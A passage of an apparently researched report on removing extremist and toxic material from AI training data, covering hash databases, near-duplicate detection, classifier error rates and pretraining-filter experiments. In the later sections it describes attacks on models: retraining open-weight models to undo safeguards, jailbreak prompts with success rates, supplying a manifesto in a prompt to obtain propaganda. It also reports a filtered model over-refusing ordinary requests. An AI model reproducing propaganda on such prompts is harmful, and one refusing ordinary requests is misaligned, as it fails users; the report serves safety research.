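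The clean-up did not affect models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised the new dataset but wanted companies to withdraw the "tainted models". An older version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to download until Runway ML removed it that week. Developers can avoid this problem by filtering data before training.

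### Applying this to extremist images

A developer of image models could check its training data against the shared database, which has hashes of hundreds of thousands of propaganda images and videos. It could look for exact matches, as LAION did, or approximate ones, as Amazon did.

A wrong match would usually do less harm than it did in Amazon's case. American law requires companies to report suspected CSAM but imposes no similar duty for terrorist propaganda, so the developer would usually just lose one picture among billions. The losses would also be fairly random, because perceptual hashes wrongly match pictures with similar layouts, whatever they show. A developer who only wanted to keep propaganda out of the data could reasonably accept a loose threshold.

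Correct matches are harder to deal with, because some copies of a propaganda image are worth keeping. If a newspaper prints a still from an Islamic State video with a caption explaining who made it and why, the picture and caption are useful for training a model to recognise propaganda. To keep them, a developer would have to check the source or the caption as well as the hash.

Readers could also misread a published number of removals. For months, people mistook Amazon's 1.1 million flags for a count of abuse images. If a developer announced that it had removed a million pieces of extremist content, readers would need to know how many a person had checked.

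### The shared database has almost no text

The shared database grew by about 10% between late 2022 and the end of 2025, but the number of texts in it stayed the same. The table's 2022 figures come from GIFCT, and its 2025 figures come from GIFCT's report for that year.

| Distinct items | Late 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 280,000 | 329,000 |
| Videos | 90,000 | 79,000 |
| Texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 |
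| Total | about 370,000 | about 408,000 |

Texts make up about 0.05% of the items. All of them come from PDFs, so the database does not cover the forum threads, chat messages and web pages where people also spread extremist ideas.

A cryptographic hash of a PDF file is useless for checking a typical text corpus, because the developers have already extracted the words and discarded the file. Thorley describes a better method, TLSH, which GIFCT uses to hash the text inside a PDF and measure its similarity to other text. A developer could in principle check a corpus against these hashes if GIFCT and the developer extracted the text in a similar way.

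### One manifesto in five versions

An invented example shows what each method would catch. Suppose that an attacker has published a 10,000-word manifesto as a PDF, and a developer wants to keep it out of a training corpus. Five versions are in circulation:

- the original file;
- a reformatted copy on a web page, with 100 scattered words changed and 200 words of menus and links added;
- a 1,000-word news report that quotes one passage of 100 words;
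- an 8,000-word scholarly analysis that quotes twelve passages of 50 words each;
- a paraphrase, in which a supporter makes the same case in new words.

The developer could compute a cryptographic hash of each version, look for near-duplicates, or use a classifier. To find near-duplicates, the developer uses MinHash on five-word runs. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both, and the developer treats documents with a similarity above 80% as copies.

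The manifesto has 9,996 such runs. Each changed word in the reformatted copy alters at most five of them, so about 9,500 remain. Together, the two versions contain about 10,700 distinct runs, which gives a similarity of 89%. The news report shares only 96 runs with the manifesto, out of about 10,900 in the two texts combined.

| Version | Exact hash | Similarity | Near-duplicate detection | Classifier |
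|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | match | 100% | match | probably flags it |
| Reformatted copy | no match | 89% | match | probably flags it |
| News report | no match | 0.9% | no match | may flag it by mistake |
| Scholarly analysis | no match | 3% | no match | may flag it by mistake |
| Paraphrase | no match | near 0% | no match | may flag it |

The exact hash is too fragile for this job, since a single changed word defeats it even if the developer standardises the text first.

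In this example, near-duplicate detection removes both copies of the manifesto and keeps the news report and the scholarly analysis. Its main weakness is that it misses the paraphrase, which may be just as persuasive as the original. It would also miss a translation, which would share almost no runs with the listed text.

It would also miss excerpts. If a supporter posted only the 300 most inflammatory words, the post's similarity to the whole manifesto would be 3%, the same as for the scholarly analysis. The developer could instead measure how much of each document comes from the manifesto. That would be 100% of the supporter's post, about 10% of the news report and 7% of the scholarly analysis, so a threshold of 50% would separate the post from the other two.

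Even this measure depends only on how much someone copied, regardless of the reason. A court might attach the full manifesto to a judgment, or a university archive might publish it for researchers. The developer would lose those documents along with the supporter's copy, unless someone had exempted the court and the archive.

Very short texts are another problem. A five-word slogan is a single run, and that run also appears in every article that explains the slogan, so a list that included it would act as a word filter.

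A list of manifestos would therefore have a fairly narrow use. Removing nearly all copies of a famous manifesto should make a model less able to recite it, but the model would still learn its arguments from paraphrases and from the many things people have written about it.

The classifier is the only method in the table with a chance of catching the paraphrase, but the precision formula shows that most of its flags may be wrong. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is extremist, and that the classifier finds 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a billion documents, it would correctly flag 90,000 and wrongly flag about ten million, a precision of 0.9%.

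A text classifier would probably make most of its mistakes on documents about extremism, such as news reports, histories, court records and arguments against it. A developer might accept losing 1% of a corpus, since the loss is small and Amazon discarded innocent pictures in a similar ratio, but that 1% could include much of the writing that explains what extremists believe and why they are wrong.

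## What existing text filters remove from training corpora

*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) estimates that roughly one in 2,000 documents in Dolma is extremist or hateful. This is the best estimate for a real corpus, and it is about five times higher than the manifesto example's assumption that one document in 10,000 is extremist. These documents remained after Dolma's developers had used a classifier to remove hate speech (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024, *Toxicity of the Commons*).

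### Extremist text in web corpora

Nikolaev and Mattheis randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma. They gave four language models three definitions of extremism, one from the UK government and two from researchers, and asked which documents fitted them. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked every document the four had flagged. Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 texts that both Gemma 4 (one of the four) and GPT-4o mini had classified as extremist.

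| What Mattheis found | Texts |
|---|---|
| Right-wing extremism | 9 |
| Left-wing extremism | 1 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 6 |
| News articles | 4 |
| Violent or very partisan text, but not extremist | 4 |
| Local politics that was unclear without more context | 4 |
| An attempt to make extreme ideas seem mainstream | 1 |
| A harmless text arguing against extremism | 1 |

Just over half the texts were extremist or hateful. About 200 documents had passed both automatic checks, so Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that the sample contained about 100 extremist or hateful documents. At that rate, Dolma's roughly five billion documents, excluding computer code, would include 2.5 million. Allowing for a tenfold overcount, they still estimated hundreds of thousands.

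The estimate is rough because it depends on one person's reading of 30 texts. Counting only the extremist texts would lower it to about one in 3,000. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because they had no good way to check the documents the models did not flag.

Given all three definitions at once, Gemma 4 flagged 390 documents and Llama 3.3 flagged 1,262, but GPT-4o mini confirmed only 217 of Gemma's and 280 of Llama's. Two developers who gave the same instructions to different models could therefore remove very different amounts of text, and most of the extra removals would probably be mistakes.

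Older estimates are much higher. In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Luccioni and Viviano ran three hate speech detectors on a sample of Common Crawl, and each flagged between 4% and 6.4% of the websites. These figures aren't comparable with the one for Dolma because they count websites in an unfiltered crawl and one of the detectors was just a list of phrases.

Gizmodo reported that the white supremacist forum Stormfront ranked 27,505th among the sites in C4, and that Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the text. A blocklist could remove both forums, but it would leave most of the extremist text. In the Dolma sample, the most openly extremist sites supplied only one document each, and much of the rest came from comments on message boards and general information sites.

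None of the 30 texts was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have kept such material off the open web by enforcing official lists of terrorist groups. The absence could also be due to chance, since a sample of 30 could easily contain no jihadist texts even if they made up 5% of the total. Dolma is also an English corpus, so jihadist texts in other languages would mostly be missing from it.

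The shared database would be little help in finding this material. Much of it is right-wing commentary from blogs and discussion threads, and few of the texts are famous enough for anyone to have listed them.

### Seven filters on the same pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English pages. They tested three kinds:

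- Two were word lists. The one that C4's developers used consists mainly of sexual terms, and the other, from Hatebase, consists mainly of racist and misogynist ones.
- Three were toxicity classifiers: Google's Perspective, the one used for Dolma, and profanity-check, which the developers of a corpus called the Pile used.
- Two were quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have recommended. They don't look for harmful content, but developers might hope that they remove it anyway.

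The classifiers often flagged different sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. A developer who replaced Dolma's classifier with profanity-check would remove a similar amount of text, but most of the sentences would be different.

The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia filter discarded 15% of the sentences but kept about 90% of those that the word lists or classifiers had flagged. The Reddit filter discarded 45% but still kept 69% of the flagged ones.

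"Slave" and "blacks" were among the most common matches for the Hatebase word list, and both words appear in histories of American slavery. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) advised developers not to use blocklists on web data, after finding that C4's list disproportionately removed text by and about gay people and text in African American English. Word lists also miss extremist text that contains no offensive words. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that white supremacists swear less than is common on social media, partly to avoid detection.

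### Whose mentions the filters removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whom the removed text was about. They matched names in the samples to a dataset of 10.8 million people and sorted these people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in the table includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
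|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia quality filter | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Reddit quality filter | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men of the same origin, except that Perspective removed mentions of post-colonial men and women equally often. Pornography explains part of the gap. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, though that occupation wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Many developers would want to remove that text. The same filters presumably catch sex education and reports of sexual assault too,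 but the benchmark doesn't separate these from pornography.

C4's word list had little effect on women's overall share of mentions, which was 21.5% before filtering and 21.2% after (calculated from the table). The Reddit quality filter raised the share to 24.7%. The benchmark may understate the effect of word lists because it counted single sentences, while C4's developers dropped the whole page when they found a listed word. It also covers only people well known enough to appear in reference databases.

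A follow-up paper, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at sentences that mention groups as well as named people. Among sentences that at least one of the study's four filters had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people, 48.5% of those about people who are not transgender, and 99.3% of those about Central Americans. These percentages show which filters tend to flag which groups. The share of all writing about Central Americans that the filters remove must be far lower than 99.3%.

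The researchers also asked two linguistics students to decide which of 500 sentences to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged, including a comment on a drag queen in a work of fiction. The figure for a whole corpus could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also judged each sentence without seeing the rest of the page, and they agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46). Still, this result would be unlikely if the filters were mostly right.

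### Pages about a harm and pages that promote it

Most of these filters give a text a single toxicity score. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, argues that this mixes up pages that promote a harm, which it labels "toxic", with pages that discuss one without promoting it, which it labels "topical". All other pages are "safe". An article that praises a terrorist attack is toxic, and an encyclopedia entry on the history of riots is topical. The study applies these labels separately to five kinds of harm, including "hate and violence", which covers terrorism, and "ideological harm", which covers radicalisation and conspiracy theories.

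They then used GPT-4o to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and another filtered corpus, FineWeb. In the hate and violence category, topical pages were far more common than toxic ones:

- In Common Crawl, 0.2% of pages were toxic and 1.2% were topical.
- In C4, 0.3% were toxic and 2.8% were topical.
- In FineWeb, 0.3% were toxic and 3.5% were topical.

The filters behind C4 and FineWeb evidently did little to reduce hateful content. Toxic sexual pages fell from 2.2% in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4, but the share of toxic hate and violence pages did not fall. The share of topical pages more than doubled, probably because the quality filters favoured news sites over shops.

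At these proportions, a million FineWeb pages would include about 3,000 that promote hate or violence and 35,000 that discuss it. A filter that reacts to the topic alone and catches 90% of both would remove 2,700 harmful pages and 31,500 useful ones.

Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to tell the two apart. The table shows how well it identified toxic pages.

| Category | Precision | Share of toxic pages found |
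|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |
| All toxic pages | 88% | 81% |

HarmFormer's overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85. It scored only 0.51 on hate and violence and 0.61 on ideological harm, the two categories most relevant to extremism.

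Even these scores may overstate HarmFormer's accuracy. GPT-4o labelled the test pages, so the table shows how closely HarmFormer matched GPT-4o. On a separate set of 491 pages labelled by two human experts, GPT-4o found 61% of the toxic hate and violence pages, with a precision of 73%. The researchers had also removed some of the safe pages from HarmFormer's test set, which tends to raise precision above what it would be on a real corpus.

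HarmFormer would still wrongly remove far fewer pages than a filter that reacted only to the topic. Suppose it found 44% of the toxic hate and violence pages, as in the test, and wrongly flagged 5% of the topical ones, which is an assumed rate because Mendu and colleagues do not report one. In a million FineWeb pages, it would remove about 1,300 toxic pages and 1,750 topical ones.

### News, scholarship and testimony

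Most of HarmFormer's false positives were what Mendu and colleagues call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. Nikolaev and Mattheis found the same problem with much larger models. One of the four news articles in their sample reports that Afghan clerics had threatened violence over the release of a Christian convert, and it quotes a cleric's threat. Both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini classified the article as extremist speech.

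Filters may also remove scholarship, because a historian of a violent movement has to quote it, sometimes at length. HarmFormer processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 words, so it may process a long quotation without the criticism that follows.

Survivors' testimony may be even harder to classify. A survivor often repeats the insults and describes the violence in the first person, without the neutral tone of a news report. The students in the follow-up cited first-person testimony as a reason to keep 16 of the sentences. Writing against extremism has to state the claims it answers, often in equally heated language. The two models flagged one such text in the sample of 30.

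A filter that reliably distinguishes toxic pages from pages that only discuss extremist movements can leave the discussion in the corpus. Otherwise, the model will learn about these movements mainly from propaganda the filter missed and accounts too mild to trigger it.

Some pages don't fit either label. One source of the extremist and hateful texts in the Dolma sample was an archive of leaked chats from extremist groups, which investigators had published to expose the groups. The archive doesn't promote hatred, even though the chats in it do, but a classifier receives only the chats once a crawler has separated the text from the site.

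Developers also have alternatives to deletion. Arnett and colleagues, who worked with old books and newspapers, rated texts from 0 to 3 for several kinds of bias and for violence. They proposed keeping mildly toxic texts with a content warning and having a model rewrite the worst ones. Warnings seem to suit news and testimony well. Rewriting is less suitable, since a survivor's account loses its value as testimony once a model has softened it.

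None of these removal rates measures the effect on a trained model. A filter could delete thousands of news reports with little effect if other pages contain the same facts, while deleting a few rare testimonies could remove information found nowhere else. Mendu and colleagues left training a model on filtered data for future work, as did Stranisci and Hardmeier. Measuring the effect requires training models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus and comparing them.

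### Removal without notice

Many wrongful removals on platforms probably also happen because the platform confuses showing a harm with promoting it. But users can see that a post is gone, and their appeals give the platform evidence of its mistakes, as with the Colombian police cartoon.

A developer that filters a corpus gets no such evidence. Nobody tells a web page's author that a filter has dropped it, and the author has no reason to suspect it, because the page is still online. The author may not mind, and some would rather keep their work out of training data. The removal mainly harms people who later use the model, and they can't tell which missing page led to a poor answer.

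Developers therefore have to look for these errors themselves, by reading samples of what their filters remove. Outsiders can do this only when they know which filter a developer used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. Most no longer released their filtering scripts, and many recent reports described the filtering only in very general terms.

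## Controlled experiments on removing material before training

Researchers have trained models with and without particular kinds of text, and their results seem to conflict. Reducing the amount of toxic text in the training data made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. Removing most or all text about a dangerous technical subject left models with little knowledge of it, even when researchers later tried to train them on it, and did little harm to their other abilities.

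No published experiment appears to have removed extremist material specifically. To predict the effect, a developer has to extrapolate from experiments that removed toxic language or technical subjects, both of which have something in common with extremist material.

### Toxicity filters in 2023

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models. Each had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than leading models have. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Google's Perspective classifier and removed those that scored above a cut-off. They then measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it identified toxic text from other sources.

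The table gives their results for a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter. The changes are relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

| Documents removed | Share of data removed | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 2.3% | no change | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 5.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 14.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 24.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
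| Score above 0.3 | 39.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on C4's list | 21.4% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 7.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

On average, the strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced the model's ability to identify it by only about 5%, which looks like a good trade for the developer. But the loss was very uneven. The score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, which people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. The DynaHate result is more worrying for filtering extremist material, because its writers also try to get past moderators.

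These losses remained even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the model before each test, training it further on a smaller set of texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The fine-tuning evidently did not make up for everything the model had missed in pretraining.

The filtered models also had less text to learn from, which could explain some of the decline, but not the result in the last row of the table, where a model trained on 7.8% less data became better at identifying toxicity. Longpre and colleagues recommend this reversed filter to anyone building a model to detect toxic text. The reversed filter also raised scores on ordinary questions by 1.7% on average, while the strictest toxicity filter lowered them by 2.7%.

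Their strictest quality filter discarded more than half of C4, keeping the text that most resembled Wikipedia and books. This filter instead raised toxic output by 9.6% and improved identification of toxic text by 1.8%. Books probably explain part of this, since they contain a lot of swearing and sex but score highly for quality.

### Adding posts from 4chan

Few people now use a model straight after pretraining, so the toxicity of the finished model matters more than that of the raw one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to correct later. They trained two models of about one billion parameters on each of six mixtures, which combined a fixed amount of C4 with enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. The largest mixture had 25.7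 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Of the material used in these experiments, the 4chan posts come closest to extremist text. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) collected 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board between 2016 and 2019. *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, their paper on the collection, reports a large amount of hate speech and coded language, and links 4chan and similar sites to the radicalisation of people who committed mass shootings. But much of the board is about news and elections. It had 189,000 posts on the day of the Christchurch attack and 390,000 on the day of the 2016 US presidential election.

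As expected, models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxicity and, up to a 4chan share of 20%, also wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues then tried to correct them in several ways, including steering, which shifts some of the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares models trained on clean text with models trained on 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and a higher prediction loss means the model has become worse at predicting ordinary web text.

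| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, uncorrected | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, uncorrected | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
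| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The preference training result is the most impressive, because developers widely use that method. Preference training barely changed the clean model but cut the 4chan model's toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 13.0. The 4chan model's advantage under steering is less consistent. At roughly the same prediction loss, the clean model with strong steering did slightly better on Real Toxicity Prompts than the 4chan model with medium steering, but much worse on ToxiGen. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers changed the clean model little and cut the 4chan model's toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.1 to 25.8, only slightly below the clean model's 28.0.

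Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts could easily be chance.

Their explanation is geometric. A model represents many more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

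E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, for all j other than i

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. E ranges from 0, where a developer can adjust the concept without disturbing any other, to 1, where another concept lies on the same line and the two can't be adjusted separately. In a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 features, the rarest features were the most entangled, and their entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples. A model that has seen very little toxic text may therefore have no separate direction for toxicity that a developer could suppress.

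Li and colleagues say they have given "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. That claim is much too strong for models of this size. Steering worked best when 10% of the training data was toxic, and its benefit shrank when they added more. They acknowledge that the best share would differ for other models.

The experiment also used far more toxic text than a real extremism filter would deal with. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one in 2,000 documents in Dolma (0.05%) is extremist or hateful. A 10% share of 4chan posts is roughly 200 times as large. The experiment shows that a lot of toxic text can be better than almost none, but a developer filtering Dolma would be reducing a share that is already very small.

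### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering with several other methods to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm and had a language model rewrite harmful ones with explanations and warnings. They turned the worst pages into moral lessons and into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a request. They also inserted a tag into harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from text likely to carry the tag.

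With the whole package, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time instead of 38.8%, and scores on standard tests did not fall, but the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. These figures are weak evidence about filtering alone, which seems to have been the weaker part of the package. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both Maini's and Li's teams found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data.

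Rewriting keeps a subject in the corpus, but it can lose facts. One of Maini and colleagues' examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that some people "did very hurtful things to others". The published excerpt does not mention Duluth, the year or the souvenir trade. A model trained on that excerpt would learn that lynching was wrong but not much about what happened.

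### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect models whose weights (their trained parameters) anyone can download. Users can retrain these models, and earlier researchers had usually undone post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps of retraining. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material.

They filtered out text related to biological weapons in two stages:

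1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any document in the corpus that contained fewer than two of these terms stayed in.
2. A classifier could then read the flagged documents and return harmless ones to the corpus.

The stricter filter skipped the second stage and removed everything flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part. The milder filter used the classifier only in the final part, where it reduced removals to 4.96% of documents. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

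O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using filtered data for some of them. They tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

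The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models with the best post-training safeguards. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but it did not give filtered models the knowledge they had never acquired.

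Filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract with each question. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and a prompt that contained the answer.

An extremist could exploit the same weakness by pasting a manifesto into a prompt and asking for a new version. Moderators could also use it by giving a filtered model a glossary of a movement's terms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for biology, in which a company would connect its model to a restricted database only when a trusted user needed it.

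### Anthropic's weapons filter

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models of an undisclosed "medium" size and does not give the share of data removed. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

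On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

Scores for science, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show whether those scores dropped. The comparison is clean, but the unfiltered model scored so low on the subject that the test could show little effect from filtering.

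The choice of classifier may matter for an extremism filter, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They first tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. A large model given written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to check the documents the small one had flagged. This combination did not lower the score on the weapons test at all. The resulting model did slightly better than one trained without any filter, whereas the small classifier alone gave the 33% reduction. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differed too much from the artificial test documents.

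### Removing medicine word by word

Most filters keep or discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

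There was a good reason to filter parts of documents rather than only whole documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Radford had worked on, picked up some French from quotations in the English pages its developers had trained it on. A model could presumably pick up slogans quoted in news reports, even after a filter had removed every page of propaganda.

Rathi and Radford tested two versions of token filtering. In the milder one, medical words stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the stricter one, a blank marker replaced each medical word. They compared both with a filter that dropped whole documents. In one set of tests, they varied how much the filters removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and token filtering consistently did less harm to the model's performance in biology for the same loss of performance in medicine.

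Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. With the stricter token filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall.

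The researchers then asked whether they could still teach a filtered model to refuse medical questions. This was a real worry, since a model might need to understand a subject to know when to decline. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally, and tested them on new examples:

- The model with the stricter token filter refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests.
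- The model with the milder token filter refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.
- The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had not learned the difference.

A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse requests in the removed domain, but this depends on how the developer filters. Rathi and Radford think the task was easy for the first model because it only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which it could do without understanding medicine.

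They checked this idea by testing whether the models' internal activity distinguished neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, although they could still separate medicine from everything else. For extremism, this may be the most important result. A company could accept a model that refuses every question about building a nerve agent, but it would probably want its model to refuse to write a recruitment post and still explain the post's slogans to a teacher. Both requests are about the same movement and use the same words, so the model has to distinguish between them within the domain.

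### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The models in these experiments are far weaker than commercial ones. A recent case involves a much more capable model, but it is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled study. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

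The removal roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model could still do most of the test. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Someone who understands how software works can rediscover many ways to break it, while rare facts about a virus are harder to work out from first principles.

Persuasive writing is more like hacking in this respect, because a model learns it from speeches, advertising, novels and ordinary arguments. Removing propaganda from the training data would not remove the model's ability to write it. A user who supplied the ideology in the prompt could probably get competent propaganda from a filtered model, unless post-training had taught the model to refuse.

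### Why the results clash

O'Brien and colleagues noticed the conflict and suggested that filtering works well against knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small number of documents. If a developer removes every paper on how to modify a virus, the model can't easily fill the gap. They suggested that filtering works less well against what they call propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request, because these don't depend on any particular fact. A model trained without a single insult still has all the words it needs to make new ones.

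Rathi and Radford reach a similar view by considering which words are familiar to a model. A model that has never seen medical terms can recognise them as unfamiliar. Toxic text is mostly ordinary words that the model has seen thousands of times in other settings, so it can recognise toxicity only by understanding how the words work together.

Model size is not a good alternative explanation. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, close to Longpre's 1.5 billion and Maini's 1.7 billion, and filtering still removed medical knowledge very effectively. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of Maini's models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones, whereas O'Brien's own models trained without the biology material did.

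Still, nobody has tested the explanation directly by removing a body of knowledge and an attitude from the same corpus with the same kind of filter, then attacking the two resulting models in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation. It fits the results well, but so far those results come from experiments designed for other purposes.

The results also conflict partly because the researchers defined success differently. Rathi and Radford wanted their filtered model to be unable to answer medical questions, while Longpre and colleagues counted it as a loss when a filtered model could not identify hate speech. In both cases, training on less of a certain kind of material made the model worse at handling it. Whether that is good depends on whether anyone needs the model to handle that material.

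### Extremist material contains both

A single manifesto may include instructions for making a weapon, a movement's names and symbols, and many pages of contempt for a group of people. The experiments suggest that a filter would affect these parts differently.

| Part of the material | Closest experiments | Probable effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical instructions for attacks | O'Brien and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | Lasting ignorance, at little cost to other abilities |
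| Names, symbols and coded phrases | Rathi and Radford | Lasting ignorance, which would also hamper moderators |
| Hatred and praise for violence | Longpre and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Less hateful output at first, but poorer recognition and perhaps harder correction |

The case for filtering is strongest for the technical instructions, which are also easier to define than extremism. A developer could remove them with the same filter whether they came from a terrorist handbook or a chemistry forum.

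Most of the behavioural labels in GIFCT's database are for glorification, and few are for recruitment and instruction. A training-data filter modelled on the database would therefore mostly remove material that expresses attitudes, where the evidence for filtering is weakest.

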